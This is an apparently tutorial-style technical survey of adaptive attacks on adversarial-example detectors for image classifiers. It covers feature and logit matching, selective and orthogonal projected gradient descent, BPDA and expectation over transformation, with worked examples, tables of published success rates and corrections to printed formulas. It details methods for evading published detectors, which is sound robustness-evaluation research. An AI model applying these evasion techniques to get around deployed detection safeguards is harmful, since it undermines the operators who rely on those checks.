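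The successful loss describes the detector less exactly than the one that failed, but it provides gradients that gradient descent can use. If all $K$ networks choose the target, low uncertainty is likely but not guaranteed, because their probabilities may still differ and the detector will draw new random sets. An image can also pass the detector when some of the networks disagree, as long as all of them are close to a tie. With $\kappa = 0$, the new loss is therefore a violation sum for slightly different requirements.

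### Imitating a natural image

Feature matching avoids writing down the detector's rule at all. The attacker picks a natural image $x_t$ of the target class, which the classifier labels correctly and the detector passes. They then alter $x$ until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of $x_t$:

$$\min_{x' \in S_\varepsilon} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the activations at some layer. If the match is perfect, everything the network computes from that layer onwards is the same for both images. The altered image therefore gets the label $t$, and if the detector uses only those later computations, it also gets a passing score.

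An approximate match can be enough. Suppose $x_t$ passes with a detector score of −0.5, and the score changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between representations. Then any $x'$ whose representation is within 0.25 of that of $x_t$ also passes.

*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, before most of the detectors it later defeated. The researchers tested it on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, allowing each colour value to change by up to 10 levels out of 255. The classifier never gave the altered picture its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the label of the picture being imitated, although the loss didn't include labels. On other networks the figure was 97% to 100%. Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered pictures' representations were outliers and found that they behaved like those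 of natural pictures close to the one imitated, which is a problem for a detector that looks for unusual activations.

### The noise test

The statistical detector in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) was a harder test for feature matching. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Roth et al. observed that noise tends to push an ordinary adversarial example back towards its true class, but does not cause this drift in a natural image. They reported detecting 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false positives, and said that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

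Leaving out a normalisation step, the detector computes the following for the predicted class $y$ and every other class $i$, with $\eta$ as the noise:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The detector flags the image if the total is too high for any $i$. Tramèr and colleagues separated the total into two parts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, to understand why earlier attacks had failed. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops close to the decision boundary, where noise often flips the label, so $s_1$ is high. PGD goes well past the boundary and makes the classifier far more confident than it is on natural images, so $s_2$ is high. Roth and colleagues had tested a version of PGD that averages its loss over the noise, which lowers $s_1$ but leaves $s_2$ abnormally high.

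For example, a natural image might have a lead of 10 between its top two logits, which noise reduces to 9.5 on average, for a total of 0.5. If PGD produces a lead of 40 that noise reduces to 30, the total is 10. The adversarial image keeps its label under noise more reliably than the natural one, but the detector flags it because the lead fell too far.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore matched the logits of a natural image from another class, which keeps the confidence at a normal level. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, for which they report that the defence claimed a 71.4% detection rate. Their attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise but only 10% with ten, because a detector with more tests needs a more lenient threshold for each to keep false positives down. When they also averaged the matching loss over the noise, the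 detector caught none.

The detector still caught some images from the first version because matching the clean image's logits does not control how the logits change under noise, which the detector also checks. Averaging over the noise fixed this, but only in combination with the right objective, as the earlier failure of averaged PGD shows.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed almost the same attack. They imitated the average logits of all natural images with the target label, both with and without noise, rather than imitating one natural image. They tested four noise levels at a 5% false positive rate. The detector caught between 48.8% and 88.2% of the images when the attack averaged an ordinary loss over the noise, and at most 2.2% when the attack imitated natural logits. Both attacks had the same information and budget, so the comparison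 isolates the effect of the objective unusually well.

They then trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attack that added this detector's loss to the imitation loss, with a fixed weight, cut the detection rate to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against such attacks, the detector caught only 2.9%. So a weighted sum can work well, perhaps because the imitation loss was already moving the image towards logits that a detector would accept, which left less conflict between the two terms.

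### Generative classifiers

Feature matching also simplified an attack on a much more complicated defence. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) proposed a classifier that models what images of each class look like, instead of going directly from an image to a label, and rejects images that fit badly. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked combines three networks and uses random samples to compute each class's score from four terms. Its best detector measures the KL divergence between an image's class probabilities and the average probabilities for training images of the same class, and flags the image if the divergence is too high.

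The first attack minimised that divergence directly, because the detector thresholds it, but this took a lot of computation and did not work. Matching an intermediate output of the model to that of a natural image from another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version takes features from a standard pre-trained network as input, rather than pixels. Matching those features instead was even simpler and succeeded on every image, because they determine everything the model computes afterwards.

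On MNIST, the same kinds of attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The defence mislabels unaltered images in up to about 10% of runs because of its random sampling, so the attack may have had little room to improve. With the sampling held fixed, an attack that lowered the true class's score and stopped as soon as the image also passed the detector succeeded 100% of the time.

### Why matching may fail on robust models

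Matching requires hundreds or thousands of activations to take particular values, although a joint solution needs only one label and one acceptable score. These extra constraints are harmless on ordinary networks, where a tiny change to the pixels can move the representation almost anywhere.

Adversarial training, which trains a network to label attacked images correctly, makes it harder to match another image's representation with a small change. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to alter images to match the representations of other images while staying within a fixed $\ell_2$ distance of the originals. On standard networks, small changes were enough to get close to the target representation. On adversarially trained networks, they could not get close until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training.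 When they removed the limit, the altered image came to look like the target image, so it would no longer count as an adversarial example.

Tramèr and colleagues infer that their logit-matching attack would probably fail if the noise test protected an adversarially trained classifier, and they leave a better attack on that combination as an open exercise. Engstrom and colleagues did not test any detectors, so this remains a prediction. Even if the attack did fail, we would learn little about the detector, because many images may have the right label and a passing score without resembling a particular natural image internally.

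### Exact functions that gradient descent cannot minimise

The two-pixel image with the disc-shaped detector shows that an attack can fail even when its loss is exact. The detector flags everything within 0.3 of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Starting at $(1,1)$, an attack that minimizes the violation sum with signed steps of 0.2 moves to $(0.8, 0.8)$ and then $(0.6, 0.6)$, which has the wrong label but lies inside the disc. Only the detector's term is now positive, and reducing it means raising both pixels, so the next step returns to $(0.8, 0.8)$. The attack alternates between these two points forever, whatever $\lambda$ is.

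The plain weighted loss with $\lambda = 2$ reached a joint solution from the same start in three steps. It succeeded because it rewards a lower detector score even when the image already passes, which kept the second pixel high from the first step. The detector adds nothing to the violation sum until the image is inside the disc. The incentive that causes perturbation waste can therefore also steer the search away from the disc before the image enters it.

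Taking the larger of the two values doesn't help. On the diagonal, where the two pixels are equal, each function's gradient has two entries of the same sign. Signed steps therefore stay on the diagonal, which contains no joint solutions. Small unsigned steps on either merged function go from $(1,1)$ to the joint solution at $(0.6, 0.8)$.

The problem is worse at the centre of the disc, where the detector's score has a sharp peak and no well-defined gradient. If the defender uses $0.09 - \|x - (0.5, 0.5)\|_2^2$ instead, the detector flags the same images, and the gradient at the centre is exactly zero. The classifier's term is zero there and adds no gradient, because the image already has the wrong label. The violation sum is therefore positive with zero gradient, and descent stops at an image that the detector flags. The standard attack on the classifier also ends at the centre, so an attacker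 who copied Carlini and Wagner's two-phase method would begin the second phase at the one point from which descent cannot move.

A small random displacement usually lets the search leave the centre and reach a joint solution. With $\lambda = 1$ and very small unsigned steps, about 70% of the directions available within the budget lead to one. The rest lead to $(0.75, 0.5)$, a local minimum on the edge of the budget where the detector still flags the input.

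On real networks, an attacker has to judge from experience whether a loss will be easy to minimise. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues designed a detector that flags an image if noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. They tested it with an attack that tried to minimise the sum of four loss terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this evaluation because they thought gradient descent was unlikely to reduce all four terms together. Their own attack, which used no combined loss, searched the straight line between a high-confidence adversarial example and the natural image, and often found a point that passed both tests.

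Tramèr and colleagues also easily defeated EMPIR, a defence without a detector in which three networks vote on the label, using a loss they knew to be inexact. An attacker needs to fool only two of the networks, but they averaged all three networks' probabilities and attacked the average, planning to write a better loss if this failed. The attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

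## Working on one constraint at a time

An attacker can choose before each step which of the two constraints to work on, instead of merging them into one function. Bryniarski and colleagues built two attacks on this idea, selective and orthogonal projected gradient descent. Both avoid perturbation waste and the search for a good $\lambda$, but each can get stuck in a different way.

### Choosing a function before each step

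Selective descent checks the current label. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the attack takes a step that lowers the classifier loss. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers the detector score:

$$d_k = \begin{cases} \nabla \mathcal{L}(f,x_k,t) & \text{if } f(x_k) \neq t \\ \nabla g(x_k) & \text{if } f(x_k) = t \end{cases} \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi_{S_\varepsilon}(x_k - \alpha\, d_k)$$

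The attack projects only onto the perturbation budget, which takes little compute. In effect, it minimises the detector score subject to the label constraint. When a step loses the target label, the attack takes ordinary gradient steps on the classifier until the label returns, so it never has to find the nearest misclassified image.

The rule works on the sine-cosine example, where every fixed $\lambda$ puts the minimum at an endpoint that violates one of the two constraints. The classifier is wrong when $\cos x \le 0.8$, and the detector passes the input when $\sin x \le 0.8$. Suppose the attack starts at $x = 0.1$ with a step size of 0.5. While the classifier is right, each step adds $0.5 \sin x$ to $x$.

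| Step | $x$ | $\cos x$ | $\sin x$ | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.100 | correct | passes |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.989 | 0.149 | correct | passes |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.975 | 0.223 | correct | passes |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.944 | 0.330 | correct | passes |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.877 | 0.480 | correct | passes |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.738 | 0.675 | wrong | passes |

The fifth step reaches a joint solution. From the same start, the equally weighted sum has a slope of about 0.895, so the first step goes to −0.348. Clipping returns it to 0, and the attack stays there. The sum gives the detector half the weight at a point where the detector does not flag the input.

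Bryniarski and colleagues also write the rule as a single loss, equal to $\mathcal{L}$ when the label is not $t$ and to $g$ when it is. Like the exact functions of the previous section, this loss is zero or less exactly at the joint solutions. It also works with cross-entropy, which the violation sum does not. A class that is not the most likely one has a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is above zero, at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. However, the loss jumps where the label changes, and the gradient does not account for the jump.

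In the example, if the attack continues after step five, it lowers the detector score even though the input already passes the detector. This moves the input to 0.372, where the classifier is right again. The attack finds another joint solution at step eight, then leaves it too. At 0.372, the detector requirement holds by 0.437 while the classifier requirement fails by 0.132, which is perturbation waste by the formal definition. The claim that selective descent "completely eliminates" such waste is therefore a little too strong. However, the waste is temporary, and an attacker who saves every successful image loses nothing by it. Continuing to lower a passing score can also produce images that pass a stricter threshold.

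Lapid, Dubin and Sipper give a different version of the rule in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), where they use both attacks to train detectors. Their loss includes the classifier term while the label is still correct and, independently, the detector term while the detector flags the image. When both conditions apply, the attack adds the two gradients, as a violation sum does. When neither applies, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. Implementing selective descent from this formula therefore produces a different attack from the one in the 2021 preprint.

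Selective descent has no $\lambda$, but the scale of the detector score still matters if the attacker uses raw gradients. For example, if the sine-cosine attack starts at $x = 1.2$, the detector flags the input, and two steps on the detector score lead to 0.757, which satisfies both constraints. If the defender multiplies the score and its threshold by ten, the first step is ten times as long, and clipping leaves the attack at 0, where it stays because the cosine is flat there. Normalising each gradient removes this dependence on scale. The attacker may still want a different step size for each function, which is a milder form of the problem of tuning $\lambda$.

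### Removing the part of a step that undoes the other goal

Alternating has a more serious weakness when the two gradients nearly oppose each other. On the two-pixel image with the disc-shaped detector, selective descent with signed steps of 0.2 cycles endlessly between $(0.8,0.8)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$, as descent on the violation sum does.

Carlini met the same kind of conflict when he attacked the honeypot defence in 2020. His remedy was to remove from each classifier step the part that changes the detector score. Let $u$ be the gradient of the classifier loss and $v$ the gradient of the detector score. The part of $u$ that lies along $v$ is $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}v$, and subtracting it leaves

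$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

For example, take $u = (3,1)$ and $v = (-2,1)$. Their dot product is $-6 + 1 = -5$, and $\|v\|^2$ is 5, so the fraction is −1 and

$$u_\perp = (3,1) + (-2,1) = (1,2).$$

The dot product of $(1,2)$ with $v$ is zero, so a small step against $(1,2)$ leaves the detector score almost unchanged. The dot product of $(1,2)$ with $u$ is 5, so the same step still lowers the classifier loss. A step against $u$ would lower the loss twice as fast, since $u \cdot u = 10$, but it would also raise the detector score.

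Carlini cleaned only the classifier steps in this way, while the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues cleans both kinds of step. When the image already has the target label, the attack removes the part of $v$ that lies along $u$. With the same gradients, that leaves $(-2,1) + 0.5 \times (3,1) = (-0.5, 1.5)$, which is orthogonal to $u$.

On the two-pixel image, the correction stops the attack from cycling. At $(1,1)$ the classifier gradient is $(2,1)$, and the detector gradient points along the diagonal. Removing the diagonal part leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$, so the attack lowers the first pixel and leaves the second at 1, since it is already at its maximum and can't be raised. Signed steps of 0.2 go to $(0.8,1)$, $(0.6,1)$ and, after clipping, $(0.5,1)$, which is a joint solution. Carlini wrote that the plain and corrected versions are equivalent given enough steps, and that the correction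 only saves time. But this example shows that with a fixed step size, the plain version may never reach a joint solution.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The formula for the orthogonal step in the 2021 preprint is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} - \operatorname{proj}_{\nabla \mathcal{L}} \nabla g.$$

In standard notation, $\operatorname{proj}_a b$ is the projection of $b$ onto $a$. Read that way, the formula subtracts a multiple of $u$ from $u$ itself:

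$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|^2}\,u = \Big(1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|^2}\Big)\,u.$$

This can change only the gradient's length and sign. With the numbers above, the factor is $1 + 5/10 = 1.5$ and the result is $(4.5, 1.5)$, so the attack would take a longer step in the direction that worsens the detector score. If $u \cdot v$ were larger than $\|u\|^2$, the factor would be negative and the step would raise the classifier loss.

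The intended meaning is clear because the preprint's next sentence describes the result as orthogonal to $\nabla g$. The result is orthogonal if the subscript denotes the vector being projected, which reverses the usual convention. Lapid and colleagues reprint the formula in the same form. The preprint also makes a smaller error in its selective loss, where the switch tests the label of the natural image $x$ when it should test the label of the current image. The natural image never has the target label, so taken literally, the detector term would never apply.

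Carlini's 2020 note has the right direction but the wrong denominator. It subtracts

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\,v,$$

which is correct only if the two gradients have the same length or are already orthogonal. In the example it gives about $(1.59, 1.71)$, whose dot product with $v$ is −1.46 instead of 0. In general the formula removes a fraction $\|v\|/\|u\|$ of the conflict, here about 71%. If the detector gradient is twice as long as the classifier gradient, the formula removes twice as much as it should.

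The 2021 results suggest that these errors in print were not in the code. A rule that only rescales the gradient would follow nearly the same directions as selective descent, yet the success rates of selective and orthogonal descent differ by more than 40 percentage points in places. This evidence is indirect, since different step lengths could also change the results. The preprint's abstract named only orthogonal descent. The abstract that Bryniarski and colleagues published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022 names both techniques, but it describes both as "orthogonalizing the gradients", which fits only orthogonal descent. Anyone reimplementing the attack should check numerically that the step and the other function's gradient have a dot product of zero.

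### Where the protection runs out

Even with the right formula, an orthogonal step leaves the other function unchanged only to first order, so the change is negligible only for very small steps. Suppose a detector accepts images within distance 1 of some point $c$, so that $g(x) = \|x-c\|^2 - 1$. By Pythagoras' theorem, an orthogonal step of length $a$ raises $g$ by exactly $a^2$. Five steps of 0.2 raise it by 0.2 in total, while ten steps of 0.1, which cover the same distance, raise it by 0.1. Shorter steps reduce this drift but do not eliminate it, and the attack relies on later detector steps to correct it.

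Signed steps can remove the protection altogether. For example, $(3,1)$ and the corrected direction $(1,2)$ have the same signs, so a signed step is the same with or without the correction. Clipping to the budget or to the pixel range can also destroy the orthogonality. Neither signed steps nor clipping did any harm on the two-pixel image, where the correction happened to change the sign of one entry.

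The correction also slows progress on the chosen function, and slows it more as the gradients get closer to pointing in opposite directions. The table compares an orthogonal classifier step with a plain one at the same step size $\alpha$.

| Cosine between gradients | Length of the step | Reduction in classifier loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| −0.9 | 44% | 19% |
| −0.99 | 14% | 2% |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

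When the gradients are exactly opposed, the orthogonal step is zero. In the sine-cosine example it is always zero, because the input is a single number and no direction is orthogonal to the gradient. The orthogonal attack therefore cannot move from $x = 0.1$, while selective descent succeeds from there in five steps. On the two-pixel image with signed steps, the orthogonal attack succeeded and selective descent failed.

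The orthogonal rule can restrict an attack much more than necessary, because it holds the detector score still even early on, when the score has room to rise. When the gradients agree and a plain step would lower both functions, the rule also removes the helpful part of that step.

Designers of detectors sometimes rely on conflicting gradients as a defence. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed a detector that makes 50 altered copies of an image, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours. It flags the image if too few copies get the same label as the original, or if the copies' internal representations differ too much from the original's. They argue that these alterations weaken an attack, so the attacker needs a large change to fool the first test, but a large change would shift the representation and fail the second. The gradients for the two tests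 would therefore cancel out.

Gradients can cancel only when an attacker adds them, which selective descent never does. An attacker could therefore treat the label test and the representation test as separate functions and switch among three goals instead of two. He et al. used ordinary PGD and the orthogonal attack in their adaptive tests. If the conflict is as strong as they describe, it would also weaken the orthogonal attack, so testing selective descent as well would be useful.

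### Older methods and what their guarantees cover

Both rules resemble optimisation methods from the 1960s. Boris Polyak's switching method takes a step on the objective when the constraint holds and on the constraint when it is violated. Selective descent is the same scheme with the detector score as the objective and the target label as the constraint.

For convex functions, a short argument shows that switching must find a joint solution. Let $\ell$ be a margin loss, positive whenever the image lacks the target label. Suppose that $\ell$ and $g$ are both convex, and that some image $z$ within the budget satisfies both requirements by a margin $s$, so that $\ell(z) \le -s$ and $g(z) \le -s$. Until the attack succeeds, every step is on a function $h$, either $\ell$ or $g$, that is positive at the current image $x_k$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

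$$\nabla h(x_k) \cdot (x_k - z) \;\ge\; h(x_k) - h(z) \;>\; s.$$

If no gradient is longer than $G$, expanding the square of the new distance to $z$ gives

$$\|x_{k+1} - z\|^2 \;<\; \|x_k - z\|^2 - 2\alpha s + \alpha^2 G^2.$$

Projecting onto the budget cannot increase this distance, because the budget is convex and contains $z$. With a step size of $\alpha = s/G^2$, each step reduces the squared distance by more than $s^2/G^2$. An attack that starts at distance $D$ therefore succeeds within $D^2G^2/s^2$ steps. With $D = G = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, this bound is 100 steps.

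The argument holds even when the gradients of $\ell$ and $g$ conflict, because a step on the classifier brings the attack closer to $z$ even if it raises the detector score. But the argument depends on convexity, which deep classifiers and most detectors lack. It doesn't apply to the sine-cosine example, where both functions are concave, even though the attack succeeds there.

The orthogonal rule is closer to J. B. Rosen's 1960 gradient projection method. Unlike projected gradient descent, Rosen's method projects the gradient before taking the step, so the step runs along the edge of the allowed set. For curved constraints, it adds a correction that returns the search to the edge. It projects only for constraints the search has reached, whereas the orthogonal attack projects from the first step, even when the image satisfies the constraint by a wide margin.

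Without convexity, methods of this kind are usually guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where no small move improves the objective without violating the constraint. For the orthogonal attack, such a point is an image where $u$ and $v$ are parallel and the corrected step is zero. The classifier may still label that image correctly, so proving that the attack converges would not show that it succeeds.

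The more recent *Orthogonal Directions Constrained Gradient Method* (Schechtman, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2023) studies how to minimise a non-convex objective over a smooth manifold, such as a surface defined by nonlinear equations. Its results do not carry over directly to detectors, because a detector's requirement is an inequality and a ReLU detector's boundary can have corners. The evidence that these attacks work on real networks therefore comes from experiments.

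### The honeypot defence in 2020

Carlini's attack on the honeypot defence was the first of these experiments. The defence's designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks and 0.76 against their own strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes 6.3 times larger. Carlini's weighted loss had already reduced the AUC to 0.46, and alternating with corrected classifier steps reduced it to 0.02. At a threshold that rejected 10% of natural images, the detector caught none of the attacked images.

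The attack took Carlini two and a half hours from his first look at the code, and he published a recording of every keystroke. The budget and the defence stayed the same, so the second fall must come from the search. But Carlini changed two things at once and gives no figure for alternation without the correction, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

### Four published detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues then ran their two attacks against four detectors from leading conferences. One was an updated version of the honeypot defence that ignores a random sample of neurons when it compares activations. Dense Layer Analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, trains a second classifier on the activations of the network's dense layers, in which each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, compares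 the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. Tian and colleagues expected the two to disagree on adversarial examples, which they thought lie near sharply curved decision boundaries. The fourth detector uses techniques from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images.

The table gives the success rate of targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets under two $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The second column gives the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues list from the original evaluations.

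| Detector | Originally | Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| | | selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | ≤ 13% | orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| | | selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | ≤ 9% | orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
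| | | selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The original figures are only roughly comparable because they are not success rates. The preprint gives the worst published result as a detection accuracy of 73.9% for Dense Layer Analysis and an AUC of 0.95 for Sensitivity Inconsistency. The gaps are so large that the difference in metrics hardly matters.

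At the usual budget and a 5% false positive rate, at least one attack succeeded every time against each detector. The preprint's main claim of 0% accuracy at a 0% detection rate refers to this setting. Some attacks failed at the smaller budget and the stricter threshold. For the honeypot defence, the preprint's text gives a success rate above 99.9% even at a 50% false positive rate, but its table lists 93% and 92%.

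Success rates also depend partly on how well the attack searches. Every joint solution within a budget of 0.01 is also within 0.031, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger budget on the same images and targets. The one-point drop between those two figures is small enough to be chance, but the success rates are still only lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

Neither rule was best on every detector. At the 50% threshold, the orthogonal attack did much better on the honeypot and Sensitivity Inconsistency detectors. Selective descent did better on Dense Layer Analysis, by the widest margin at the small budget and a 5% false positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possibility is that the two gradients were nearly opposed on Dense Layer Analysis, which made the orthogonal steps too weak, but nobody seems to have measured the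 angle between them. An evaluator who had run only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that Dense Layer Analysis stops most attacks at the small budget. Running both attacks takes little time, since those on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on a single GPU.

To attack the real defences, the researchers used the designers' own code and models for three of the four detectors. They had to convert the honeypot models from one software library to another, which could have accidentally weakened the defence. They therefore sent the resulting images to the honeypot's designers, who confirmed that the images evaded the original detector. The designers of Dense Layer Analysis also confirmed the results against their own detector.

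The steganalysis result is weaker evidence about the published defence. That detector tabulates how often one difference between neighbouring pixels follows another. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it from MATLAB code, replaced its final ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network, and left out a second, more elaborate set of features. They argue that the ensemble was not essential and that the elaborate features would have added little. Their result shows that a detector using the simpler features can be evaded, but only suggests the same for the full system. They ran only the orthogonal attack, because the detector could process just one image per second.

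This detector also scored attacked images about the same as natural ones. If the two sets of scores had identical distributions, 95% of attacked images would pass at a 5% false positive rate and 50% would pass at a 50% rate. The measured rates at the small budget were close, at 98.8% and 54%, and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5. Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push the score below that of the unaltered image. Against the honeypot defence, by contrast, over 90% of attacked images scored lower than the typical natural image.

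Before the attackers could apply either rule to the steganalysis detector, they had to give it a usable gradient. The detector rounds pixel differences to whole numbers and counts them, so a tiny change in a pixel does not change the counts. The attackers replaced each count with a sum, to which each difference contributes its actual value divided by the whole number it is rounded to. A difference of exactly 2 contributes $2/2 = 1$, the same as counting it once, but the contribution now varies smoothly with the pixels until the difference reaches the next whole number. The printed formula divides by zero when the difference is 0, so working code has to treat that case separately.

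## Other reasons detectors are hard to attack and to test

Ordinary PGD does not apply to a classifier with a detector because the attack must satisfy two nonlinear constraints, but attacks on detectors also fail for reasons that would remain with only one. For example, the steganalysis detector counts rounded pixel differences, so an attacker would get no gradient from it even if they ignored the classifier and only tried to lower the detector's score. A tester who mistakes this kind of failure for robustness will overrate the detector.

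### Scores without a usable gradient

Suppose a feature-squeezing detector coarsens each colour value to 0 or 1. With $p(x)$ as the classifier's list of probabilities, the detector's score is

$$s(x) = \|p(x) - p(\text{round}(x))\|_1.$$

Both 0.62 and 0.63 round to 1, and the derivative of rounding is zero except at 0.5, where the result jumps. The coarsened copy therefore contributes nothing to the gradient of $s$, so gradient descent can lower the score only by moving $p(x)$ towards $p(\text{round}(x))$. If the coarsened copy still has the correct label, this pushes the image back towards that label. Lowering the score then appears to conflict with fooling the classifier, although an attack could do both by also changing the coarsened copy's label.

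Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced a remedy, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real detector forwards, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the step cleans up the input, the identity function is often a good enough approximation. For rounding, that means using a slope of 1 instead of 0. That slope is wrong for a tiny change but useful for a larger one, since lowering a value from 0.52 to 0.49 changes the rounded value from 1 to 0. The smooth pixel counts that Bryniarski and colleagues used against the steganalysis detector serve the same purpose.

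The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* has a less obvious flat spot, which comes from ranking its two scores. Its recovery score measures how badly small networks rebuild the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. Its logit score measures how much the prediction moves when the detector slightly transforms the image, relative to the change in the internal features. The detector converts each score to its rank among natural images, then converts that rank to the matching value on a standard normal curve. Ranks change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacked image that scores above every natural image also keeps the top rank as the attack lowers its score, until that score falls within the natural range. The researchers therefore replaced the ranking with a straight line when they computed gradients for their own attack.

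Some defences deliberately make the gradient uninformative. Xiao and colleagues proposed a network in which each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps, and the gradient describes a region too small to guide an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that for some hard-to-differentiate losses, attacks that use only the model's outputs work better than attacks that use gradients. Such an attack can try changes large enough to cross the jumps and keep the changes that help.

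### Random scores

A detector that adds noise or samples neurons gives a different score, and a different gradient, each time it runs. The standard response is to follow the average gradient, an approach known as expectation over transformation. If $r$ stands for the random choices, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[g_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x g_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x g_{r_i}(x).$$

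The number of samples matters a lot for signed steps. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 samples cuts the noise to 0.1 and raises this to 84%, and averaging 900 raises it to 99.9%. An attack with 50 steps and 900 samples per step needs 45,000 gradients, and an evaluation that uses fewer samples to save computation can make a random detector look strong.

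The average score can also be the wrong quantity to minimise. Suppose the score for an image is −3 in 40% of runs and 1 in the other 60%. The average is −0.6, which looks like a pass, but the detector flags the image in most runs. An evaluator should therefore measure success by counting how often the image passes on fresh random draws.

The randomness in *GeoDetect* comes from a random batch of clean examples. The detector compares their embeddings with the image's embedding, using a model that handles both pictures and text. One version averages the distances to the ten nearest neighbours in the batch. These neighbours change with the batch, so an attack optimised against a single batch may exploit quirks that the next batch does not share. The researchers built their attacks on one batch and tested them on another.

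### Several statistics at once

A detector can combine statistics so that an attacker who improves one makes another worse. Roth and colleagues' noise test worked like this, because PGD made the label stable under noise but left the classifier far too confident. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* squares its two normalised scores and adds them:

$$\text{RLT}(x) = R(x)^2 + L(x)^2.$$

Because the detector squares both scores, an unusually low score is as suspicious as an unusually high one. If the two scores are independent on natural images, a threshold of about 6 gives a 5% false positive rate. An attacker who lowers the recovery score $R$ from 4 to 0 reduces its square from 16 to 0, but lowering $R$ further to −3 raises the square to 9, and the detector flags the image again.

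*USAD* provides some evidence that combining statistics helps the defender. It tests whether a batch of images, taken as a whole, differs from natural images. One statistic compares how widely the classifier's internal features spread, and the other compares how they fluctuate when the detector adds noise to each image. With batches of ten attacked images and a 5% false alarm rate, the spread statistic alone flagged every batch under ordinary PGD, but only 18.6% when the attack also minimised that statistic. The noise statistic's detection rate fell from 48.6% to 38.8%. The combined test still flagged 81.8% of batches when the attack minimised the combined statistic, and 99.8% when each batch had twenty images.

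In *A Few Large Shifts*, whether the combination helps depends on which attack the tester uses. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got right or the detector flagged, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 50%.

| Detector uses | Orthogonal attack | Weighted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery score only | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Logit score only | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| Both | 80.8% | 68.5% |

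Adding the logit score to the recovery score raises measured robustness by about 25 points under the orthogonal attack but lowers it by 7 points under the weighted attack. Both attacks give only upper limits on robustness, so the fair comparison uses the lower figure in each row. By that measure the combination is more robust, at 68.5% against 56.2% and 46.5%. An attacker who ran both attacks on every image could lower these figures further.

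### Losses that do not track success

Even with good gradients, a weighted loss can be lowest at an image that the detector flags. The loss in *A Few Large Shifts* is the negative cross-entropy of the true label plus $\lambda$ times RLT. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the RLT term, which is limited because an image can't rank higher than first. With 5,000 natural images for the ranking, each normalised score is at most about 3.72, so RLT is at most about 27.7.

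Suppose a joint solution has a cross-entropy of 5 and an RLT of 3, while a flagged image has a cross-entropy of 40 and the maximum RLT. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is −2 for the joint solution and −12.3 for the flagged image, so a perfect optimiser would return the flagged image. The joint solution has the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.42.

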